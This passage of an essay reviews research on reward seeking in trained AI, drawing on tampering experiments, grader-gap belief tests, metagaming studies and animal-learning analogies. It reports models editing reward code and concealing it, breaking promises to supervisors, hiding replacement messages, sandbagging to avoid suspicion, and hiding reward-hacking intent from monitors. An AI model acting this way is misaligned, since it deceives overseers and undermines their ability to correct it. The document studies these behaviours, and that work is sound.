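The incentive view accounts for the change more easily, because taking the drug makes its cues trigger wanting and, in some people, sensitises the system that responds to them. This fits Byrnes's point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that someone can know that brain signals are rewarding without coming to want them. Experience isn't enough either, since many people try a drug and never become addicted.

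The view that treats reward as evidence explains why some people abstain from heroin, but it has trouble explaining why others use it. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know its source. But two lines that look unequal still look unequal after we have measured them, and heroin still attracts people who know that its pleasure is no sign of anything good. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a *rational* agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead. An actual agent might, depending on whether the part of it that learns from the signal can use the knowledge that the signal is fake.

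### Proofs about agents that maximise reward

Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent which maximises reward will interfere with it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. It separates the reward that the designers intend, which depends on the true state of the world, from the reward that the agent gets, which depends on a measurement. For instance, a cleaning robot that gets its reward from a camera could change the picture by cleaning the room, or it could leave the room as it is and hold a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera.

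Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always gives the full 1, that honest work gives at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and that the agent can tamper at any time. With a discount of γ, an agent that always tampers earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the most that any agent can earn. If the agent instead does one step of honest work and then whatever is best, it earns at most

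r + γ / (1 − γ).

Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r. If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.8. The advantage is largest on tasks the agent does badly, because honest work earns the least reward there.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that tampering is always available and never has consequences. Suppose instead that each time the agent tampers, there is a probability p that engineers notice and cut off all further reward. An agent that always works honestly earns 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. One that tampers once and then goes back to work earns an expected 1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 8, which is less than 8 once p exceeds about 3%. With these numbers, fairly modest supervision would keep a reward maximiser honest for as long as it could not escape that supervision.

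Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made an earlier argument of this kind in 2011, about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that let it replace what it observed with anything it liked. An agent that maximised reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward. An agent with a fixed goal would also use the box, if it judged success by its observations. Only an agent that sought knowledge would have no lasting use for it, because observations it had made up would teach it nothing. The argument assumes that the box can alter the agent's standard of success.

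In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues modelled an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some situations. They proved that without further assumptions about where the errors are, no learning method can guarantee good results. An agent does better if it can check the reward in one situation using information from other situations. An agent that treats reward as evidence would need this ability to recognise a fake reward.

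In later work, Everitt and colleagues described an agent that judges each plan by its current reward function. If that function rewards collecting diamonds, a plan to rewrite it scores badly because it leads to fewer diamonds. Such an agent has no reason to change its reward function, although it might still feed false inputs to the sensors it uses to count diamonds. It might also have a reason to stop engineers from correcting the function.

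Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward signal even if it had never done so in training. In their example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that it can increase its reward by controlling what the camera sees, and it would then have an incentive to prevent people from taking the paper away.

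For this argument to hold, the agent must think of both hypotheses, see the value of testing them and have no strong built-in bias towards the intended one. Testing must require giving up little reward, and the agent must be able to overcome the people who would stop it. Cohen and his co-authors defend each of these assumptions as likely for an advanced agent, though they accept that some are contestable.

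The more basic assumption is that the agent plans in order to get reward. Cohen's agent, like the pleasure-seeker in the table, tries to seize the reward channel as soon as it suspects that it exists. An agent that had learned to care about the state of the world might understand exactly how the camera works and have no interest in covering it. The proofs show what a reward maximiser would do, but Turner and Christiano disagree about whether training produces one, and only experiments on trained systems can help answer that question.

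### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and took one of three forms. In the first, an external check supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

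When Llama's reward for summaries was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, measured by their overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. With an external check, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Averaged over a task, the gap between grade and quality reached 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. From the proof, we would expect a larger gap for summaries, because tampering can raise the reward most where honest work scores worst. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity makes the honest reward less certain.

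Even models whose grades did not affect their reward overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so more than half of the 0.92 inflation could be ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic and film reviews, the same models showed almost no inflation or even underrated themselves. The most useful comparison is between the second and third conditions, which differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward.

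A policy-gradient update can train a model to inflate its own grades even if the model has no desires and doesn't represent its grade as its reward. Suppose the recent average reward is 0.8. A grade of 1 is 0.2 above that baseline, so it becomes more likely, and a grade of 0.6 becomes less likely. The algorithm applies the same reward to the summary and to the grade, so it also makes any summary that came before a high grade more likely, whether the summary was good or bad. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do this and still perform the task.

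The experimenters also gave these models the reward channel and trained them through it, so the models didn't seize anything. All the views except the one based on evidence are consistent with what happened, and even on that view, a training algorithm that can't recognise a fake signal will learn from it. A better test would be to tell an untrained model that its grade was its reward and see whether it immediately gave itself full marks. A pleasure-seeker should do so, while an agent shaped by incentives should need some rewarded practice first.

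### Models that could change their scoring code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, came closer to such a test. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the score, from telling users what they wanted to hear about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model a new task in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward. It had never been rewarded for editing that code.

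The trained model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that would hide the change. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, had the same access and never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training the first model to stop gaming the easier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The result counts against the idea that a model will take control of its reward as soon as it can, since both models could see the code and only the one with relevant practice ever edited it. They differed somewhat as people who have taken a drug differ from people who only know about it. The comparison is inexact because the model had practised on other ways of raising its score, so any attraction had spread from those to the reward code. The earlier tasks may have made files that determine a score act something like a cue. Or they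 may have taught the model to aim at high scores in general, in which case training created a reward-seeker that behaved much as Cohen's argument predicts. Forty-five cases are too few to decide between these readings, and the models were much less capable than today's.

Further training could quickly raise a tampering rate of about one in 730. Suppose engineers continued training with DeepSeek's algorithm, which samples 16 answers to each question, on tasks so hard that only tampering earned a reward. About one group of answers in 46 would include tampering. The one answer that tampered would get a weight of about +3.9, against −0.26 for each of the others, and so become considerably more likely. At a rate below one in 100,000, the algorithm might go through more than 6,000 groups without a single case to reward. Training can reinforce tampering only once it has happened, just as Olds's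 rat had to walk into the right corner once before it could learn to go back. Earlier practice with milder cheating therefore matters even if it gives the model no desire for reward, because it makes the first act of tampering likely enough to occur during training.

More recent models have interfered with their scoring far more often. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, in some cases by tampering with the way the task measured its speed. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of runs. METR thought the rates differed partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

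A visible scoring function could be a cue that attracts models previously rewarded for gaming scores, or it could give any model that pursues a high score a better chance to cheat. We can't tell which from METR's figures, because METR tested a finished product and did not control what OpenAI rewarded in training. The 2024 experiment included a comparison model that had never practised gaming a score. Making the same comparison for a model as capable as o3 would require training a second version on tasks that never reward cheating, so engineers would first have to find and remove every loophole in those tasks.

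## Do trained language models aim at what their graders reward?

As long as a grader rewards good behaviour, a reward seeker earns the same reward as a model that does good work for its users' sake, so training can't correct the reward seeker. Højmark and colleagues compare this to a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right, a mistake that shows only when someone moves the coin.

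To do the same for a language model, experimenters need a case where the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another. If they changed the real grader and kept training, they would change the model's habits along with its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed about its grader, then watched what it did.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers taught the model about the grader's preference through *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as established fact. If they had put the preference in the prompt, a capable model might not have believed it, or might have guessed that someone was testing it and done what it thought the tester wanted.

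Most of the claims were about Python style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a written-out loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at once. The researchers chose these styles because none is more correct than its alternative, so a model has little reason to switch except that somebody prefers it.

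An early version of the test failed because it gave models a belief about only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law preferred comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to serve its users could likewise adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users prefer it too.

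The final version therefore makes the grader's preference conflict with someone else's. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both then do programming tasks that don't mention these preferences. If the copies differ, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The copies learn the preferences from about 4,600 documents for each side of the conflict. These documents never describe how AI models respond to the preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Other comparisons replace users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.

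Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the result the grader gap. If p₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the rival doesn't, and p₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are the other way round, then

gap = p₁ − p₂.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. But percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time can rise by only five points. For many comparisons the researchers therefore use log-odds:

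Δ = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)].

On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% gives a gap of about 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% gives only 0.16.

### Models with known aims

To check the test, the researchers needed models whose aims they already knew. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and told it to act for one of three authorities (users, the grader or leadership) in tasks where pleasing each one required different actions. They kept the attempts in which the model obeyed, deleted the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal. Training on the results produced three models, one for each authority.

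On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three models. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b already favouring the grader before they trained it. That is plausible, because the training did move the model towards users. But the result suggests that the test is better at showing how a model has changed than whom a single model serves.

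Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned reward hacking less strongly.

Writing Python comprehensions isn't a way to cheat, and the documents contained nothing about editing tests. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only a habit of editing tests, it should not have become more sensitive to the grader's preferred Python style. The larger gap suggests that it had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

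### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved during a training run meant only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

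On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whichever other authority the grader was set against. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed elsewhere, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

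Following a grader's preference in quotation marks does no harm, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but it can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

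| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, under the first belief and 0.09/0.91, or 0.099, under the second. The logarithms of these odds are 1.90 and −2.31, which differ by about 4.2, so the odds were about 68 times as high under the first belief. For the early checkpoint, the logarithms are −0.41 and −1.15, which differ by about 0.7, so the odds were roughly twice as high under the first belief.

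The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did little to make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, making it keep its word even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task done.

In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, so it should make the promise and break it. In a second honesty test, which pressed the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

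### How reliable is the belief test?

The late checkpoint might simply remember the documents better, and it does mention them more often in its written reasoning than the early one. When the researchers counted only attempts in which a model recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still grew. But very few of the early checkpoint's attempts qualified, at most 1.1% on each of ten of the task sets.

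The models' reasoning also mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, so a model that seems to choose the grader over the leadership may often not have thought of the leadership at all. This could be a sign of reward seeking, since the models with known aims also recalled their favoured authority's wishes best. But the average gap doesn't distinguish overlooking the leadership's wishes from knowingly overriding them.

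A more serious problem is that a simpler test gave a different result. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not do so more consistently. The early checkpoint favoured the grader by more in two of the three positions where the researchers placed the statement. Another model, GPT-5.5, reversed its preference when the researchers added a one-line label that tends to make models think about what a task is testing. With the statement in the user's message and no label, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and 19 over the leadership. With the label, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

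Højmark and colleagues trust the document-based test more. They argue, reasonably, that a prompt can reveal that it is a test, and that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions of any kind. They also favour the document-based test because it found the increase they expected, but that is weak support when the increase is what they were trying to establish.

The researchers name several other limits. The trend comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might change more than the intended beliefs. The test compares only the authorities the researchers chose, so it could miss something that influences the model more than the grader does, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. Finding no gap would also be ambiguous, because the documents might have failed to implant the beliefs. If future models recognise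 implanted beliefs, they could hide their real preferences.

Each result also comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most six points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap.

### What models write about their graders

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examined the written reasoning of o3 during the same training run. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. OpenAI uses the word for a model's reasoning about scoring or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario it was given.

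The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of the run and 20.6% by the end, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In another test, incentives did affect how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. This reasoning increased over the run when the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that scoring below the threshold would block it.

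A model can think about its grader and still ignore what the grader rewards, so metagaming isn't the same as reward seeking. In a test that asked models about their desire for power, o3 considered more and more possibilities about what the test rewarded as the run went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Safety training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of attempts before safety training to 58.3% in the released model. On the test that threatened to block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

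OpenAI could not tell whether this last apparent success meant that the model had started to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), shows that training can have the second effect. The researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to reward hack. The model learned to hide the intention but kept reward hacking at a significant rate.

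The model need not have planned to deceive anyone, because the updates make any kind of sentence less likely if it lowers the score. But after this kind of training, researchers can't take a model's silence about the grader as evidence that it isn't thinking about the grader.

### The case that this is ordinary test-taking

Critics of the metagaming study dispute that a scenario has a clear boundary. A task's writer may think of the grading as outside it, but the model has only the text and must work out what the writer wants. When the writer obviously plans to mark the task, thinking about how they will mark it is part of understanding it. Students do this in exams, and most people don't conclude that those students care only about marks.

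One of OpenAI's examples supports the critics. The model had to say whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". A model could hardly answer that without reasoning about oversight. OpenAI also says that metagaming is not harmful in itself and is useful for many purposes.

Critics also point out that the same models usually just do the work when someone uses them for an ordinary task. On this reading, a model learns to treat tasks that look like exams as exams, and behaves differently elsewhere. OpenAI's figures from real use are consistent with this. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These figures could be too low, though, because they include only what the models wrote down.

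The critics are largely right about metagaming, since a student who works out what an examiner wants is usually trying to do what the examiner asked. Their argument works less well against the belief test. In the promise task, the late checkpoint usually broke its promise even though the documents it received stated that its developer wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues agree that context matters. They treat reward seeking as something a model does on a particular kind of task, and their evidence comes mainly from coding.

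### Grader awareness inside the network

Researchers can also look for thoughts about grading in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor that reads this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of those episodes, the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

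The other finding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Fable 5's internal states differ between training environments that are easy to exploit and ones that are harder. This difference grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model didn't write out. Anthropic also used *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening an internal feature while the model runs. When Anthropic steered Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

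The steering result matters more than the monitor result, because a model could represent its grader without using that information. If weakening the representation changes behaviour, the representation was probably helping to produce it. The lower reward is harder to interpret, because the model may have been using its knowledge of the grader to score well, or steering may have made the model worse in general.

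Digital Applied (2026), in an article on the system card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation, and active exploitation in 6%. This affected how Fable 5 presented its work, not the code. It hedged, used phrases like "as you asked" and made a show of being transparent.

These mannerisms could be habits. If a grader gives higher marks to answers that sound transparent, training can make such phrases common without giving the model the aim of pleasing the grader. If the model's representation of the grader triggers the habit, steering would weaken the habit just as it would weaken an aim. To distinguish the two, researchers could convince the model that its grader dislikes the phrases and see whether it stops using them.

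### Cheating rates measure something else

Researchers have more data on how often models cheat than on why. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarise a set of articles, one of which was missing, and could pass the automatic check by inventing a summary of the missing article. All the leading models they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and two Claude models least.

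The same study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of exploitation in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings. Telling models not to exploit a task, or letting them give up on it, reduced cheating but didn't end it.

Newer models still cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

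Cheating doesn't by itself show what a model's motive is. A low rate of cheating doesn't rule out reward seeking either, because a model that seeks reward has no reason to cheat when it expects the grader to catch it. Cheating and reasoning about reward can also change separately. In the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied, the model reasoned more and more about reward while successful reward hacking stayed very rare.

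Two of the settings from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to measuring a motive. In one, the model works in customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In the other, the model is an email assistant that sees a message recommending replacing either it or a different assistant. The researchers measured how much more often it hid the message when the message recommended replacing it. Like the belief test, both settings compare situations that differ mainly in what would help the model's rating.

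How often a model cheats still matters to anyone who relies on its work, whatever its motive. Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour.

### Comparison with devalued food pellets

The belief test resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats pressed a lever less after the pellets it delivered had become associated with sickness. In both, the experimenters changed what the subject knew while it couldn't perform the action, then tested it without any reward to learn from. A habit should survive such a change, as it did in rats with long training. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour changed a great deal, so it was not acting only from habit.

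However, the experiments changed different things. Adams and Dickinson made the pellets worth less to the rats. The documents changed which behaviour would earn a high score but not the value of that score, which is like convincing a rat that its pellets now come from a different lever.

Longer training also made rats less sensitive to the change and o3 more sensitive, probably because the rats repeated one action for one kind of food, so a fixed response was good enough. A model is trained on many tasks with different graders, and a fixed response that suits one may fail on another. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on nearly every task.

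This evidence counts against the view that reward changes a system's habits without becoming something the system pursues, at least for o3 before its safety training. Christiano predicted that training would favour systems that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded, while Turner expected that trained agents would mostly not pursue reward. The evidence fits Christiano's prediction better. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, leaving its task unfinished. This is close to what Turner meant by taking the reward without the pizza. But the researchers measured how the model acted on its beliefs about a grader, and never offered it reward itself.

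The results provide little evidence about drive or pleasure. To find a drive, researchers would have to show that the model pursued a high score more strongly after going without one. To find pleasure, they would have to identify an internal reaction to success that they could separate from the model's pursuit of success.

The incentive view has slightly more support. It predicts that signs of the grader will attract a model's attention, and on tests designed to reveal reward seeking, o3 checkpoints with command-line access searched for grading scripts and similar files in about a quarter to a third of attempts. But a model that was only planning how to score well would search for them too. A better test would show the model a reminder of its grader that contained no new information. The reminder should make the model try harder to please the grader if the incentive view is right, but should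 not change its behavior if it is only following a plan.

None of these experiments shows whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model might please its grader so that its developers don't retrain it, or so that they give it more freedom later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of model as reward seeking because both do what the grader rewards while someone is supervising them. The two kinds would behave differently once pleasing the grader no longer served the second kind's further aim.

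The o3 checkpoint that gave a user an even number instead of an odd one made no attempt to look well behaved. This is only weak evidence that it aimed only at the score. A model with a hidden aim would have more reason to be careful, but this checkpoint had not been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect a penalty for misbehaving openly.

Højmark and colleagues also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion, perhaps to win the approval of whoever checked its work or to protect some other aim.

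An experiment closer to devaluation could help separate the two motives. Researchers could use documents to convince a model that its scores no longer affect how anyone trains or uses it, while its grader goes on producing them. A model that wanted high scores as a means would lose its reason to please the grader, while one that wanted them for their own sake would keep trying to please it. A model acting from habit would also continue, so researchers would first have to rule out habit with the original belief test. They would also have to make sure the model believed the documents, since a model that suspected a test might go on pleasing the grader whichever motive it had.

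## How a trained system comes to have the goals it has

A rat that gets food from a machine may also have heard a click, seen a lever and run to a cup, and it is less hungry afterwards. The rat could come to pursue any of these. Similarly, when a coding model's program passes the tests, the model has usually also solved the problem, helped the user and pleased the grader. As long as these occur together, the reward doesn't show which one the engineers intended, yet the trained model may pursue one and neglect the others.

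### Rats that chase the signal

Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled data from 1,878 rats. Each time a lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, food then arrived in a nearby cup, whatever the rats did. After five days, some rats ran to the lever whenever it appeared and handled it vigorously, while others went straight to the cup. Psychologists call the first group sign-trackers and the second goal-trackers.

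The researchers gave each rat a score from −1 to +1 by averaging three comparisons. Suppose that while the lever is out, a rat presses it 30 times and enters the cup 10 times. The first comparison is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. If the rat touches the lever on 80% of trials and the cup on 40%, the second is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it takes two seconds to reach the lever and six to reach the cup, the third is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. The average is 0.47, just below the 0.5 needed to count as a sign-tracker. By this standard, 35% of the rats were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers and 35% did some of both.

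The two groups learned at about the same speed. Another 51 rats, which got the lever and the food at unrelated times, learned neither response. So the goal-trackers had learned that the lever meant food, but the lever did not attract them. In two other experiments, rats could make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole. Rats with higher sign-tracking scores did this more (the correlations were 0.62 and 0.64), so the lever itself had become a reward for sign-trackers.

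Sign-tracking depends on dopamine more than goal-tracking does. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, who injected a dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had already learned both responses. Higher doses made the rats approach the lever less but hardly changed their visits to the cup. This supports Berridge and Robinson's view that dopamine makes cues attractive. If dopamine only helped rats learn what predicts food, blocking it after learning should not have affected the two responses so differently.

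Researchers only partly understand why the same reward produces different targets. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that the tendency to sign-track is heritable and that hardship early in life makes it more common. Animals are also more likely to approach a cue that has a definite location and that they can handle, such as a lever, than a diffuse one, according to *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*. The target can also change with further training. In *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, which used alcohol as the reward, some rats that would have counted as goal-trackers after 10 sessions were sign-trackers by the end of 24.

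### When a means becomes an end

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that something people first do as a means can become an end in itself, which he called *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a former sailor who still longs for the sea, though he may have gone to sea only to earn a living and may now be a wealthy banker. Allport was arguing against theories that trace every adult motive to a few inborn needs.

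The idea describes a change without explaining how it happens. A critic could also object that the sailor still gets something from the sea, such as excitement. Researchers can use outcome devaluation, the method Adams and Dickinson used, to test whether a means has become an end.

Sign-tracking has been tested this way. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats kept approaching the lever after the food had lost its value, but went to the cup less. The lever seemed to have kept its appeal. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that later work has contested this result. Rats' willingness to work for a cue is also often short-lived when no food follows, as Meyer and colleagues point out, whereas the sailor's longing would last much longer.

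A language model could have a more lasting functional autonomy than a rat. A rat keeps learning after pressing a lever stops producing food, so the lever can lose its appeal. A model's weights stay fixed once engineers stop training it, so if it has learned to pursue passing tests, it will not lose that goal when the rewards end.

### How cues share credit

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how an animal divides credit among cues that occur together. In a simplified form, the value of each cue changes by

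ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(λ − ΣV).

Vᵢ is the value of one cue, αᵢ is its learning rate, λ is the value of the reward, and ΣV is the total value of all the cues present. The part in brackets is a prediction error, and the same error updates every cue's value. More noticeable cues have higher learning rates.

Suppose a loud tone and a dim light always come on together before food worth 1. The tone has a learning rate of 0.3 and the light 0.1.

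| After trial | Tone | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

On each trial the tone gains three times as much value as the light, so it ends with three quarters of the total. The light predicts the food just as well, but learning stops once the two values add up to 1. The tone gets an even larger share if it starts earlier. If it is already worth 0.9 when the light first appears, the light gets only a quarter of the remaining 0.1. Byrnes calls this blocking effect "finders keepers".

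If an experimenter now puts the tone at one end of a box and the light at the other, a rat that chooses by value should go to the tone. In this sense the more noticeable cue becomes the goal. But the rule describes only a cue's value as a predictor, and goal-trackers show that an animal can learn what a cue predicts without pursuing it.

The division of value also lasts only as long as the cues appear together. If the tone sounds alone and no food comes, its value drops from 0.75 to about 0.53 in one trial. If the light then comes on alone and food follows, its value rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. So an animal can correct the mistake if it meets the cues separately while it is still learning.

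### The agent that ran right

Credit sharing may explain why the game-playing agent in the 2022 coin experiment learned to run right. The agent could use the direction at every step, while the coin mattered only at the end, so the direction probably got most of the credit. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The problem isn't limited to agents that pursue rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

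Byrnes thinks people are the clearest examples of agents whose learned values can conflict with their reward function. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would score such drugs highly, but they act on their learned values, which count against them. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to changing the reward to match their values. We usually admire this in people, but an engineer who had written an agent's reward function would find it worrying, because the agent would be changing the reward meant to control it.

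### How far a network departs from the rule

In the simplest network, which adds up the weighted features of a situation, features share credit much as Rescorla and Wagner described. A feature's learning rate depends on how strongly the network represents it. If one feature is represented twice as strongly as another, its weight changes twice as much, and any given change in weight has twice the effect on the output, so the feature gains credit four times as fast.

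In a large network, a feature influences the output through many layers of weights that multiply one another, so a feature that already has influence gains more from each update. As a rough illustration, suppose each cue's learning rate is multiplied by its current value, both cues start at 0.01, and the steps are small. With the same three-to-one ratio of learning rates, the tone ends with about 95% of the value and the light with 5%. A small initial advantage can therefore almost eliminate the competing goal.

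Credit assignment can also change how a network perceives its situation. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned who hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If Ned's brain then changed every connection that could have prevented this unpleasant experience, he would be less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or recognise a spider. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by training perception to make accurate predictions, not to earn reward. A policy-gradient update has no such restriction, so it can change how a language model interprets a task as well as what it tries to do.

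The rule also gives each cue a single value, but in a language model, a cue can switch a whole pattern of behaviour on or off. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no harmful answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. This training used examples rather than rewards, but both methods adjust a model's weights.

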